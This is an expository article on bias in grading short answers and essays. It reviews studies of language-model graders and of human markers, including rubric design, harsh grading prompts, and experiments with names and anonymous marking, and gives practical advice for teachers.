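A teacher can create the same problem without training anything, by pasting a few graded answers into the prompt. If the top-scoring examples are all in polished English and the weak ones are all in dialect, the grader may treat dialect as a sign of a weak answer. The closest evidence comes from *DecodingTrust* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on making predictions from records about people, not on grading. The more demographically unbalanced the examples in the prompt, the more biased the predictions were, and as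 few as 16 balanced examples made them fairer. UPchieve also noticed that the examples in its prompts changed which concepts the models looked for in the same transcript.

People often say that AI "amplifies" bias when they mean only that it reproduces it. Amplification means that the difference between groups is larger in the model's scores than in the human marks it learned from. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, measure it with the share of each group that gets the top score:

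amplification = (difference between groups in the model's top-score rates) − (difference in the human top-score rates)

In one study, researchers used eighth-graders' short answers to five questions from California's state science test. Humans had scored the answers from 0 to 2. To imitate a small testing programme, the researchers trained a BERT model on only about 1,400 answers per question. Roughly 200 of those came from English learners, of which perhaps 5 to 25 had the top score. Training reduces the average error over all the answers, so a handful of unusual ones has little influence. The model learns what a top answer looks like almost entirely from fluent writers, so it scores some equally good answers from English learners too low.

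The model widened the gap between English learners and other students on all five questions, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. For example, if humans gave the top score to 30% of other students and 10% of English learners, the model would widen that 20-point gap to about 21.2 points. The effect is small and seems to depend on the amount of training data. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners*, a 2025 study of science scoring, found no distortion when the training set included about 1,000 or 30,000 English learners, but possible problems with about 200.

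Adding training examples of under-represented kinds of writing can help. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite other students' top answers in the style of English learners, and added 20 of these to each training set. Amplification fell on four of the five questions and rose slightly on the fifth. Badola and colleagues also found that generated essays for under-represented groups can reduce bias.

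By this definition, GPT-4o did not amplify a difference in the ETS study. Asian American students' lead over the overall average was 0.6 points in the human marks and 0.4 in GPT-4o's. The Chilean tool may have amplified, copied or introduced a gender difference, and only the average past grades of women and men could show which. A grader that repeats one marker's half-point penalty in a thousand classrooms doesn't amplify it either, since each student loses the same half point, but it does spread the penalty to students that marker would never have graded.

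## Writing questions and rubrics that leave less room for bias

Teachers write the questions and rubrics, even though they can't change what a model learned in training and many have no say in which model their school buys. One large experiment suggests that a better rubric can reduce racial bias in human markers, but nobody seems to have run the same experiment on models.

### A rubric that closed a racial gap among teachers

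David Quinn, an education researcher, published the experiment in 2020 and describes it in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*. He randomly assigned 1,549 American schoolteachers to read one of two versions of a short handwritten story, supposedly by a second-grade boy, about his weekend. The versions differed only in the name of the boy's brother, which was Dashawn in one (to suggest a Black author) and Connor in the other (to suggest a White author).

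The teachers first rated the story on a seven-level scale, from far below to far above grade level, with no explanation of what any level required. On the next screen, they rated it again using a four-level rubric for how well the writer recounts an event, and they could not return to the first screen.

On the vague scale, about 35% of teachers rated the Connor version at grade level or above, compared with about 30% for the Dashawn version, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. With the rubric, about 37% put each version in the top two levels. White teachers showed a gap of about 8 points on the vague scale, and teachers of colour showed none. Teachers' scores on a test of implicit racial attitudes didn't predict the gap, although fewer than half of the teachers completed that test properly.

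The study doesn't establish how much the rubric reduced the gap. If about 775 teachers saw each version, the 4.7-point gap and the near-zero gap with the rubric each have a margin of error of about 4.7 points either way, so the rubric could have left a gap of a few points. Teachers also always used the rubric second, and some may have been more careful the second time. Quinn points out that the two scales differed in length and that the teachers didn't know the child.

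The likely explanation is that a vague scale makes teachers supply their own standard, which a stereotype can then influence. A model given a vague rubric must also supply its own standard, so a specific rubric might help there too. But models don't always react to identity cues as people do, and in some swap tests they raised scores instead of lowering them. In the study of adolescents' personal writing, a rubric made two models stricter without making them less sensitive to demographic details. Quinn also tested only a name, not dialect or informal style. The models that Jadhav and colleagues tested marked down informal essays even when told to ignore style.

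### Why the model answer matters so much

When a language model grades, the official answer may be the most important part of the rubric. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, grade answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams with the full rubric, with only the official answer, and with neither. Lin measured consistency as the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than between graders. That share was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither. Scores were also higher with neither, by about 7% of full marks.

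With the full rubric, more expensive models graded no more consistently than cheaper ones, so improving the rubric may help more than upgrading the model. However, models also wrote all the answers, so the test didn't include real students' spelling, dialect or half-formed ideas.

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, September 2026) partly supports this with results from real students. The study used a computer vision exam taken by 570 students and a machine learning exam taken by 1,038. The students wrote code, and two humans marked every submission. On the computer vision exam, Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheap model, under-marked by 1.8 points out of 35 when the prompt included the reference solution and over-marked by 3.3 when it didn't. Removing the grading guidelines or the breakdown of points changed its average error by at most 0.12 points.

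For another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removing the reference solution cut the average error from 7.5 points to 3.1. Habibullah and colleagues suggest that the model had been following the solution too closely. On the machine learning exam, the same change made almost no difference.

If a grader relies this heavily on the model answer, a narrow one could affect the scores. A single answer in textbook English, with examples from one culture, may do more harm than a slightly vague criterion. Teachers can supply two or three full-mark answers that make the same points in different styles.

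### Are points rubrics better than holistic ones?

A points rubric lists items that each earn credit, while a holistic rubric describes overall levels. Quinn's rubric was holistic because it had a single scale, but its levels described something a teacher could look for. His experiment therefore supports using specific criteria, but not points rubrics in particular.

The evidence from models is mixed, and most of it comes from essays. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested five open models in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*. With the full rubric, the best model reached a QWK of 0.60 on holistic scores. On essays by English learners, scored separately for six traits such as grammar and cohesion, it reached at most 0.32. But the two sets of essays had different writers and human markers, so the rubric type may not explain the difference.

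In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to score the same essays with and without separate criteria. Scoring separate criteria didn't consistently bring the models' scores closer to those of human markers.

A more detailed rubric doesn't reliably help either. *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) found that three of four models did about as well with a simplified rubric, while Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse as the detail increased. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 prompts on psychology assignments, with the same models and universities as the OPRAISE project. The universities' full rubrics didn't improve any of the three models and increased Gemini 3 Flash's average error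 by 1.26 points out of 100. Telling the models not to bunch their marks in the middle didn't help any of them and made Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less accurate.

Points rubrics look better for factual answers, as in the study of Linux exams. *AutoSCORE* (2025) tested a method in which one model call finds the parts of an answer that the rubric mentions and another scores them. The method raised QWK from 0.25 to 0.34 on a set of long essays, but it added little on biology questions scored mostly by counting key elements, where an ordinary prompt already worked well.

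None of these comparisons reports results by student group, so nobody knows whether points rubrics reduce group gaps. The best reason to expect that they do is that simpler wording and bad spelling barely changed the scores from Walsh and Ivan's feature-based system. A points rubric is probably the safer choice for a short answer with checkable content, but the evidence for this is indirect.

### Instructions that withhold credit

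A single harsh sentence in a grading prompt can do far more damage than a vague rubric. Habibullah and colleagues compared a neutral prompt, which described the grader as "a strict but fair teaching assistant", with a "strict" one. The strict prompt called the grader harsh and added two rules: award the minimum defensible score for incomplete, buggy or non-standard work, and "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

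On the computer vision exam, the two human markers differed by an average of 2.6 points out of 35. With the strict prompt, 14 of the 17 open models had average errors of at least 8 points, and three of them gave almost every student zero. Larger models were not reliably more accurate.

The rules, rather than the harsh tone, caused the damage. Calling the grader harsh without adding the rules changed the error of three models by less than 2 points. Calling the grader fair but keeping the rules still left one model with no usable grades. The partial-credit rule alone made two of the three models stop grading.

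The leading commercial models did better, but the prompt still raised their average error, from 2.4 to 4.4 points for GPT-5.5 and from 3.5 to 5.2 for Claude Opus 5. On the machine learning exam, the strict prompt made ten open models worse and seven better. Those seven had been marking too generously, so the added harshness cancelled some of their error, which may not happen on another exam.

The study has no demographic data, and code differs from short written answers, but a rule against partial credit could easily create a gap between groups. Suppose half-right answers deserve 2 points out of 4 and make up 40% of group A's answers and 60% of group B's. If the grader gives them all zero, group A loses an average of 0.8 points and group B loses 1.2, a gap of 0.4 points against group B. A teacher who wants stricter grading should say exactly what earns each point and leave out general instructions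 to be harsh.

### Choosing what to ask and what to credit

"Discuss the causes of the First World War" could test knowledge of the alliances, the ability to weigh causes against each other, or essay technique, and the grader has to guess which. "Explain how alliances turned a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia into a European war" leaves less to guess and makes it easier to list what a complete answer contains. A point such as "Russia mobilised to support Serbia" is either in an answer or not, unlike "shows good understanding". It also helps to tell students how many points there are, because otherwise those with more coaching in exam technique will have a better idea of how much to write.

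Rubric words such as "clear", "fluent" and "sophisticated" let the quality of a student's language affect a content score. Removing them is safer than telling the model to ignore style. If language does count, it should have its own score, so that a teacher can spot and correct harsh marking that a combined total would hide. On the English learners' essays that Kucia and colleagues used, the best model's marks for grammar and conventions were about one point out of five below the human marks, while its marks for cohesion were only 0.1 below.

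Even with human markers, language criteria can strongly affect a total score. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three readers score AI-written and student essays on a 100-point Korean rubric with 16 criteria. The AI essays scored 18 points higher on average, and spelling and register (how well the style suited the type of text) accounted for 45% of that difference. The sample included only six student essays, but any group that makes more spelling mistakes would lose marks in the same way.

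The rubric should also list acceptable alternatives to its own wording. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) altered students' short science answers before Qwen 2.5 72B graded them. Replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy more than typos did, while paraphrasing made little difference. Some of the synonyms changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so some of the lower scores were justified. Even so, if a teacher would accept "germs" for "bacteria", there is no harm in listing it.

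Rubrics should also make clear which examples count. If a question asks for a religious festival and the rubric mentions only Christmas and Easter, it may be unclear whether Vaisakhi counts. Writing "any religious festival" in the rubric avoids this problem. The grader should be instructed to flag an answer for the teacher, not mark it wrong, when it doesn't recognise the example.

### Sample answers, separate points and quoted evidence

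Sample answers seem to help most with partly correct answers, where graders are weakest. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues had GPT-4o check answers for ten ideas. When it had only two scored examples per idea, it disagreed with the expert on an average of three or more ideas for answers that contained four to six of them. It did better with six to ten examples. Huynh and colleagues added a high, a medium and a low sample answer, along with some context, to prompts that scored one criterion at a time. GPT-4o's agreement with human markers improved on all 13 criteria, while Llama's agreement improved clearly on only two and fell on three.

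Sample answers close to a score boundary should be the most informative, because they show where one score ends and the next begins. The sample answers at each score should also vary in style, so the grader can't learn to associate polished English with high marks. Both recommendations are reasonable guesses, but no study seems to have tested either on grading.

Scoring each point separately keeps a judgement about one part of the answer from influencing the rest. It also replaces a hard decision with several easier ones. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 76% with two categories to 57% with five. Some of that drop is inevitable because more categories create more ways to be wrong, but agreement corrected for chance also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34.

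It is less clear whether each point needs its own call to the model. For Llama, Huynh and colleagues found that separate calls did significantly better on 11 of 13 criteria and worse on none. For GPT-4o, separate calls did better on six and worse on four. They also cost more. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues spent about $1,000 to have two models each grade 304 answers, at thirty calls per answer, or roughly $1.60 per graded answer. A cheaper compromise is to ask for a separate yes or no on every point in a single call.

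A spreadsheet should then add up the points. In two of the runs that Habibullah and colleagues examined by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions that scored zero had an explanation that listed partial credit.

Asking the grader to copy the words that earn each point lets the teacher check whether the answer supports the score. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a system that turns a rubric into a fixed checklist, asks the model for evidence on each item, and checks that evidence against the text. Removing the evidence step lowered QWK by 0.02 to 0.05 on four sets of texts, which is small enough to be chance. A stronger reason to require quotes is that they expose credit given for something the student didn't write. Deng and colleagues found that when an answer consisted only of the word "solution", the grader sometimes filled in the reasoning from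 the reference answer and gave credit for it. The grader could not have quoted that reasoning from the student's answer.

An automatic check for exact quotes could introduce its own bias. If a student writes "dont" and the grader copies it as "don't", the check fails, and this will happen more often to students with unusual spelling. An answer that fails the check should therefore go to the teacher rather than lose the point. When the grader denies a point, it should quote the words that came closest to earning it.

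### Questions on sensitive subjects

On a sensitive subject, the teacher can often keep a student's opinion from affecting the grade by not asking for it. For example, "Was the bombing of Hiroshima justified?" could be replaced with "Give one argument that historians have made for the bombing and one against, with evidence for each," which tests knowledge of the debate.

When a course needs students to take a position, the rubric can give points for stating one, supporting it with accurate evidence and answering an objection, as long as the question asks for all three. The rubric should make clear that any position can earn full marks, and include two full-mark sample answers that reach opposite conclusions.

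Questions can also avoid asking for private experiences. For example, a teacher can replace "Describe a time when you felt anxious and explain what happened in your body" with "Explain two things that happen in the body when someone is anxious." Students can still earn both points by writing about a panic attack they had, but they don't have to disclose one.

The grader should have a separate field for flagging answers that a person needs to read, such as those that mention abuse, self-harm or danger to someone. The flag should not affect the score. Any answer the grader refuses to score should also go to the teacher, without a provisional zero. A model can miss a disclosure, especially an indirect one, so an unflagged answer may still need attention.

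### A question and rubric before and after revision

Suppose a biology teacher has taught how water moves in and out of cells and sets the question "Discuss how salt preserves food. (4 marks)". The rubric gives 4 marks for an excellent, sophisticated explanation, 3 for a good one, 2 for a basic one and 1 for a weak one.

Two students answer. One writes formally:

> People preserve cod with salt. The salt concentration is higher outside the bacteria than inside, so water leaves their cells. Without water, they cannot reproduce.

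The other writes informally about koobi, a salted tilapia eaten in Ghana:

> koobi, its fish my gran gets. theres way more salt outside the germs than in them so the water comes out of them. no water they cant make more germs

The content is the same. Under the original rubric, though, a grader could give the formal answer 4 and the informal one 2 without breaking any rule, because only the formal answer sounds sophisticated. (These scores are invented for illustration.)

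The revised question is: "Name one food that people preserve with salt. Then use what you know about how water moves in and out of cells to explain how salt stops bacteria from spoiling it. (4 marks. You can use everyday words. Spelling and grammar don't count.)"

| Point, 1 mark each | Also accept | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Names a food preserved with salt | Any cuisine; flag a food you don't recognise | "food" |
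| It is saltier outside the bacteria than inside | "more salt outside the germs" | "salt is strong" |
| Water leaves the bacteria | "the germs dry out" | "osmosis" alone; water leaving only the food |
| Without that water, bacteria can't grow or multiply | "they can't make more germs"; "they die" | "it stays fresh" |

For each point, the grader has to return a 1 or a 0 and copy the relevant words:

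| Point | Formal answer | Informal answer | Score for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | "cod" | "koobi" | 1 |
| Saltier outside | "higher outside the bacteria than inside" | "way more salt outside the germs" | 1 |
| Water leaves | "water leaves their cells" | "the water comes out of them" | 1 |
| Effect | "they cannot reproduce" | "they cant make more germs" | 1 |

Both answers now earn 4 out of 4. A model may still grade them differently despite the revision, but if it gives the informal answer a 0 for water leaving the bacteria, the teacher can see the mistake in the quote.

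The teacher also adds two samples that deserve 2 out of 4: "Salting desiccates fish, thereby inhibiting microbial growth" and "salt dries the fish out so germs cant grow". Both name a food and give the effect on bacteria, but neither mentions the difference in saltiness or says that water leaves the bacteria. The prompt now includes an example of formal English that doesn't earn full marks.

### What a narrow rubric can miss

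A third student might write about kimchi: "The salt lets the good bacteria win, and they make acid that stops the bad ones." This is part of how salt preserves fermented vegetables, and a student whose family makes kimchi may be more likely to know it. The answer earns 1 mark out of 4 under the revised rubric. A low score is defensible because the question asked about water, but a knowledgeable marker with a holistic rubric might have given more.

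The grader can flag answers that seem correct but aren't on the rubric's list. If the teacher then accepts a new point, every answer needs regrading with the updated rubric, including those the grader didn't flag.

Points rubrics can also reward lists of keywords. A rubric that credited each term would give nearly full marks to "cod, osmosis, concentration, bacteria, water", which shows little understanding. The revised rubric reduces this problem by crediting relationships, such as which way the water moves. Hong and colleagues warn that a transparent, standardised grader is easier to game once people learn its patterns. Students with tutors will probably learn them first, which would give those students a new advantage unrelated to the skill being tested.

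Some skills are hard to score point by point. A student can make four correct statements about a poem without forming an interpretation, and another can give an original interpretation that isn't on the checklist. For questions like these, a holistic rubric with a few specific levels, closer to the one Quinn used, may be fairer than a checklist, though it leaves more to the grader's judgement.

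## What human markers do when they know the student, and when names are hidden

Human markers also have to judge partly correct answers and interpret loosely worded rubrics, and what they know about the student can influence their decisions. Most research on this concerns essays and whole exam papers rather than single short answers. Some researchers gave markers identical work under different names, while others studied whether marks changed when a university started hiding names.

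### Identical work with different descriptions of the student

Malouff and Thorsteinsson (2016), in *Bias in grading*, pooled 20 experiments with 1,935 markers. Malouff describes the typical design in Teacher magazine's *The Research Files Episode 23*. Every marker scored the same few essays, some good and some bad. Some markers, chosen at random, also got information about the student that should not have affected the mark, such as a photograph, an ethnic background or an educational label. The others got either no such information or something more favourable, for example that the student was gifted.

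The same work scored an average of 0.36 standard deviations (SD) lower when the student was described unfavourably. Malouff equates this to four or five points out of 100, which is about right if marks have an SD of 11 to 14 points.

The descriptions covered race and ethnicity, educational deficiencies, physical unattractiveness and poor earlier work. None of these had a significantly larger effect than the others, and the effect was similar for primary school and university work. But the meta-analysis had only 23 results across all four kinds of description, so it could easily have missed real differences. The 0.36 is an average over very different kinds of information, so it is not an estimate of racial bias in marking.

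The average effect may also be too high, because small studies that find nothing are less likely to be published, and leaving them out would raise the average. Each result came from about 84 markers on average. If half of them saw each description, an effect had to reach roughly 0.43 SD to be statistically significant.

Malouff's explanation is the *halo effect*, in which a general impression of a person affects the judgement of a particular piece of their work. In an example from his own marking, he gave a very high score to a thesis by a student who had earlier done very well in one of his courses. A second marker then pointed out errors he had missed. Malouff's expectation of good work had influenced how he read the thesis, without any prejudice about the student's group.

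### Caste labels in an Indian experiment

Hanna and Linden (2012), in *Discrimination in Grading*, ran a larger experiment in which the marks had real consequences. In 2007, 69 Indian children aged 7 to 14 took a test in maths, Hindi and art. The top scorer in each of two age groups would win a prize worth more than half an average parent's monthly income. Hanna and Linden photocopied the papers and gave each copy a cover sheet with a randomly chosen name, caste, sex and age. They then paid 120 local teachers to mark 25 copies each. The teachers had to copy the details from each cover sheet onto a list, so they almost certainly saw the child's supposed identity.

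Papers with a lower-caste label scored about 0.08 SD (roughly 1.5 percentage points) below papers with a high-caste label. The labels for sex and age made no detectable difference. For comparison, children who really came from lower castes scored 0.41 SD below high-caste children.

Even 0.08 SD is probably an overestimate. A member of the research team had also marked every paper blind, and the copies that happened to get lower-caste labels scored 0.06 SD lower on those marks, a difference that could easily arise by chance. When Hanna and Linden adjusted for the blind marks, the penalty for a lower-caste label fell to 0.03 SD.

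The penalty seemed largest at the start of the pile. Hanna and Linden estimate it at about 0.22 SD for the first paper and close to zero for the twenty-fifth. Teachers had model answers for maths and Hindi but no rules for partial credit, so at first they may not have known what a typical paper looked like or how generous to be. Hanna and Linden think teachers used caste as a clue to where a child would rank. This fits Quinn's rubric experiment in Education Next, where the racial gap appeared only on the vague scale. However, in a simpler comparison, the penalty did not differ significantly between the first and second halves of the pile.

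Lower-caste teachers accounted for nearly all of the penalty. They marked papers with lower-caste labels 0.21 SD lower, while upper-caste teachers marked them only 0.02 SD lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Hanna and Linden did not use the blind marks to adjust this comparison or the one for marking order, so chance differences between papers may have affected both. Still, the result gives schools a reason not to assume that markers will be fair to students from their own group.

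The penalty was no smaller in maths than in art, although maths answers are usually easier to mark objectively. Hanna and Linden noticed that teachers gave partial credit even for simple maths and Hindi questions, which let them use their discretion throughout the test. The same could happen with any short answer question that allows partial credit but has no criteria for awarding it.

Results from other experiments with names vary widely. *Discrimination by Teachers* (Ramachandran, Rustagi and Soldani) reports that Indian teachers marked exams of equal quality 0.29 SD lower when the surname was lower-caste. The European evidence of bias is weaker. *A quasi-experimental study of ethnic and gender bias in university grading* (Bischoff, Ejrnæs and Rubin, 2021) describes a German experiment in which 88 primary teachers marked work slightly lower when they thought the student belonged to an ethnic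 minority. A Swedish experiment with 113 teachers found no significant difference between marks for "Carl" and "Mohammed", and a Dutch experiment found no penalty for minority names either.

### Teachers' marks and blind exam marks in Israel

The teachers in these experiments didn't know the students they were marking, but most teachers do. Researchers can't randomly assign a name to a student the teacher has taught all year, but they can compare the teacher's marks with blind marks for the same students.

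Lavy (2008), in *Do gender stereotypes reduce girls' or boys' human capital outcomes?*, compared marking with and without names in Israel's school-leaving exams. In each subject, students took a school exam and then a state exam, usually one to three weeks later. Both exams had the same format and drew questions from the same bank. The students' own teacher marked the school exam, and two outside examiners marked the state exam without seeing names.

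Lavy measured how much the difference between boys' and girls' marks changed from the blind exam to the named one. This is the name effect from earlier, except that the two sets of marks are for different exams. The change went against boys in all nine subjects, from 0.05 SD in literature to 0.18 SD in English. In English, boys were 0.11 SD ahead of girls on the blind exam and about 0.07 SD behind on the named exam, which their teachers marked.

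Teachers may have favoured girls, but there are other possible reasons for such a gap:

- **Behaviour.** A teacher might take marks off a student who skips class or disrupts lessons. If more of those students are boys, boys will lose marks on average, even if the teacher treats a disruptive girl in the same way.
- **Different skills.** Israeli schools could adjust the school mark to reflect earlier exams, so it might partly reward steady work, while the state mark came from a single sitting.
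- **Timing.** The state exam always came later. If boys tend to start revising at the last minute, they would do relatively better on it.

Lavy tested these explanations as far as the data allowed. He had no record of behaviour, so he used the maths mark each student's teacher had given the year before, assuming that a badly behaved student would already have lost marks then. Adjusting for it reduced the gap only from 0.12 to 0.10 SD. The gap also remained in exams where the spread of school and state marks was almost identical, which makes it less likely that the two exams measured different things. To check the timing, he used a second state exam in English, held four months after the school exam, and got nearly the same result.

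These checks don't rule out the alternatives completely. When Lavy adjusted for the average of all earlier teacher marks, the gap fell from 0.12 to 0.06 SD in biology and from 0.06 to 0.02 SD in chemistry. That could mean behaviour explains part of the gap. But if teachers had already been marking boys down in earlier years, the adjustment would also have removed some of the bias Lavy was trying to measure.

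Lavy's main argument for bias is that the gap varied with the teacher's sex, age, experience and family size, which suggests that it came from the teachers. This is reasonable, though students may also behave differently with different teachers. Bias probably explains some of the gap, but we can't tell from the study how much.

### Three readings of one reform in Stockholm

In autumn 2009, Stockholm University started removing students' names from written exams, but not from theses, presentations or lab assignments. Three studies of this reform have reached different conclusions about gender.

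*Biased grades* (Bygren, 2019) compared groups' average grades before and after names were hidden from examiners and found no substantial effect on the gap between men and women. Hiding names seemed to slightly lower the grades of students with foreign names, but this result depended on the choice of statistical model.

Jansson and Tyrefors (2022), in *Grading Bias and the Leaky Pipeline in Economics*, studied one introductory macroeconomics course. Each exam had seven essay questions and two multiple-choice questions. Marker bias could affect only the essay scores, because each multiple-choice question had one correct answer. After the reform, women's essay scores rose by 0.10 SD relative to men's, which is about 2.3 points on the whole exam, or a fifth of a grade. Women's multiple-choice scores did not change significantly relative to men's, so the women taking the course had probably not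 just become better at macroeconomics.

The course also drew lots to decide which teaching assistant would mark which essay question, so the study could compare male and female markers fairly. Before the reform, male markers gave male students 0.135 SD more than female students, and female markers gave them 0.055 SD more. Replacing all the male markers with women would therefore have reduced the bias but not removed it. Both differences almost disappeared once the exams were anonymous.

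The reform may also have affected what students went on to study. Women who took the course after it were about 7 percentage points more likely, relative to men, to go on to at least a minor in economics. But all their other exams became anonymous at the same time, so this can't be attributed to the change in the macroeconomics course alone.

The result is fairly convincing, although the study had data from only three terms before the reform. The study doesn't show why markers favoured men. They may have held a stereotype that men are better at economics. They may also have expected men to complain more about low marks and marked them generously to avoid an argument.

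For the third study, Jansson and Tyrefors (2025), in *The effect of an anonymous grading reform*, collected nearly every grade that the university gave from 2005 to 2013, 1.83 million in all. They used a *triple-difference* design, which combines three comparisons. Comparing exam grades before and after the reform isn't enough, because exams may have become harder. Comparing women with men solves that problem, since a harder exam affects both. But the difference between women and men may also have been changing for reasons unrelated to names. The design therefore also tracks that difference in theses, presentations and other work that kept its names:

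effect of hiding names = change in women's lead on written exams − change in women's lead on other work

The coefficients of the study's simplest model imply these leads, in SDs:

| Type of work | Women's lead before | Women's lead after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written exams, anonymous from 2009 | 0.133 | 0.127 | −0.006 |
| Theses, presentations and other named work | 0.110 | 0.064 | −0.046 |

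The effect is −0.006 − (−0.046) = 0.040 SD in women's favour. Adjusting for differences between students and courses lowers it to about 0.035 SD, which is about a third of a point if marks have an SD of 10 points.

Women's lead on written exams barely changed. The estimated gain comes from the fall in their lead on other work and the assumption that their lead on exams would have fallen as much if names had stayed on the exams. The two leads moved roughly in parallel before the reform, which supports the assumption. But a thesis is a very different task from an exam, and something else could have affected thesis grades after 2009.

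This dependence on the comparison group might help explain why Bygren found no substantial effect. Jansson and Tyrefors report that their main result holds when they use Bygren's outcomes (the chances of failing, passing and passing with distinction), so the disagreement probably comes from which grades each study included or what it compared them with.

Women gained 0.06 SD in courses with fewer than 100 participants, but there was no significant effect in larger courses. Jansson and Tyrefors suggest that markers in small classes are more likely to know the students personally. Women also gained in departments where most teachers were men (0.042 SD). In departments where most teachers were women, hiding names seemed to hurt women slightly (−0.036 SD), but the evidence is weak.

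Neither pattern fits the macroeconomics results well. Regular sittings of that exam had roughly 370 to 580 students, yet the effect was larger than the average for small courses. Female markers in macroeconomics also favoured men, so men favouring men can't fully explain the effect. Economics may be an exception. Departments with mostly male teachers also differ from others in the subjects they teach.

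Overall, the reform probably helped women a little, and more in economics than elsewhere. In Israeli schools, boys got better results when names were hidden. Jansson and Tyrefors note that studies of schools typically find a bias against boys. A university that added a fixed correction to one sex's named marks could therefore easily make marking less fair.

### Gaps that remain after names disappear

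Many people judge anonymous marking by whether it closes the gaps between groups of students. It did badly by that standard at the British university studied in Hinton and Higson's *A large-scale examination of the effectiveness of anonymous marking* (2017). The university made written exams and coursework anonymous in 2005, but students still took oral exams face to face. Using twelve years of records covering 30,674 students, the study compared those who had left before the change with those who arrived after it.

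The table gives the gaps from Hinton and Higson's statistical models, in percentage points:

| Gap, before → after | Written exams | Coursework | Oral exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black students below White students | 5.7 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 2.4 | 4.9 → 2.5 |
| Asian students below White students | 4.4 → 2.7 | 2.2 → 2.5 | 1.8 → 2.1 |
| Men below women | 3.9 → 3.3 | 2.9 → 1.7 | 2.2 → 2.0 |

Hinton and Higson conclude that anonymous marking had a negligible effect. The gap between Black and White students shrank most in oral exams, where anonymity is impossible, so something else must have caused that change. They suggest several possible causes, including better teaching, markers who had become more aware of their own biases, and students who worked harder because they trusted the process more. The mix of students could also have changed over the twelve years.

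The written exam results for Asian students are stronger evidence of bias. Their gap fell by 1.7 points while the oral gap grew slightly, as we would expect if examiners had been marking down students with Asian names. But the gap grew in coursework, which also became anonymous. The size of the changes is also uncertain, because the study's tables don't quite agree. For example, its published averages show the exam gap between Black and White students falling by 1.3 points instead of 0.4.

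Even with perfect data, a gap that remains after names are hidden wouldn't show whether the marking was fair. Suppose that group A's answers deserve an average of 65 and group B's deserve 60, and that markers who see names take an extra point off group B. Hiding names would remove all of this unfairness but only narrow the gap from 6 points to 5.

Suppose instead that both groups' answers deserve 65. Markers take 5 points off group B's answers because they dislike how its students write, and one more when they see the names. Hiding names still reduces the gap from 6 to 5, but this time the whole remaining gap is unfair. The university's records would look the same in both cases.

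Bischoff and colleagues found that an even larger gap remained when names were hidden at Roskilde University in Denmark. Their study is also closer to short-answer marking, because the exam had about twenty sub-questions that examiners scored separately, most of which asked students to interpret statistics or explain a choice of method. Students wrote their names at the top of every page in 2018 and used numbers instead in 2019. On a grading scale from −3 to 12, students with ethnic minority names averaged 2.7 points lower than other students when examiners could see the names, and 3.2 points lower when they couldn't.

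After adjusting for resits, Bischoff and colleagues estimate that visible names helped minority students by 0.35 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. The true effect could be anything from a penalty of about 0.3 SD to a bonus of about 0.4 SD, so the result does not establish that hiding names harmed these students. The estimate for gender was close to zero, with a margin of about a quarter of an SD. With roughly 900 exams, the study could not have detected an effect as small as the 0.035 SD in Stockholm.

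The 2019 students also sat a different exam and had new voluntary study sessions, which some groups may have used more than others. The study is good evidence against a very large name effect on that course, but a moderate effect is still quite possible.

### What a marker can tell without a name

Removing a name doesn't always hide who the student is. Lavy points out that girls' handwriting is often recognisable and that Hebrew verbs can reveal the writer's sex, so the Israeli state examiners weren't completely blind. He found similar gaps in subjects where students mostly wrote numbers or answered multiple-choice questions, which suggests that handwriting didn't distort his results much. Typed answers hide handwriting but still show the student's grammar, spelling and dialect.

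An answer's content can also identify the student. A teacher who has discussed a beekeeping project with one student will know who wrote the answer that mentions hives. This is most likely in small classes, where the 2025 Stockholm study also found the largest benefit from hiding names. Teachers in those classes presumably recognised some of the students anyway, so the benefit might have been larger if outsiders had done the marking.

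Hiding names also doesn't remove the effects of marking order. A marker may become stricter or more lenient while working through a pile, as Hanna and Linden's teachers may have done while learning what to expect. If the pile is in alphabetical order, the same students come first every time, and surnames often correlate with ethnicity. Shuffling the answers before marking each question avoids this.

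The halo effect can also occur within a single student's exam. The teachers in Hanna and Linden's study always marked maths first, then Hindi, then art, so a good impression from the maths section could have carried over. Marking everyone's answers to one question before starting the next makes this less likely, but names still need to be hidden. In the macroeconomics course, a different person usually marked each essay question, yet men still got higher marks than women until names were hidden.

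Anonymity can end after the marking is finished. On the macroeconomics course, the markers met again to reconsider students who were one or two points below a grade boundary. Students could then complain in person about their marks, though this usually raised the scores of only one or two. A student who complains in person is no longer anonymous, so any change at that stage needs a reason based on the rubric.

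Sweden's higher education authority says that the examiner must learn students' identities at some stage to rule out conflicts of interest, according to *Frågan om anonymiserade examinationer*, a Swedish text on anonymous exams. Otherwise, a lecturer could mark a relative's exam without anyone noticing. Systems that hide names can also fail, as Stockholm's did for some students in the first year of the reform.

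### The cost to feedback

A teacher who doesn't know whose answer it is can't write, "You've fixed the mistake you made last week." The teacher also can't see that a student who usually writes two lines has written six, or that an answer sounds nothing like the student's other work. Hiding names is therefore a poor fit for drafts and weekly exercises, where the comments matter more than the score.

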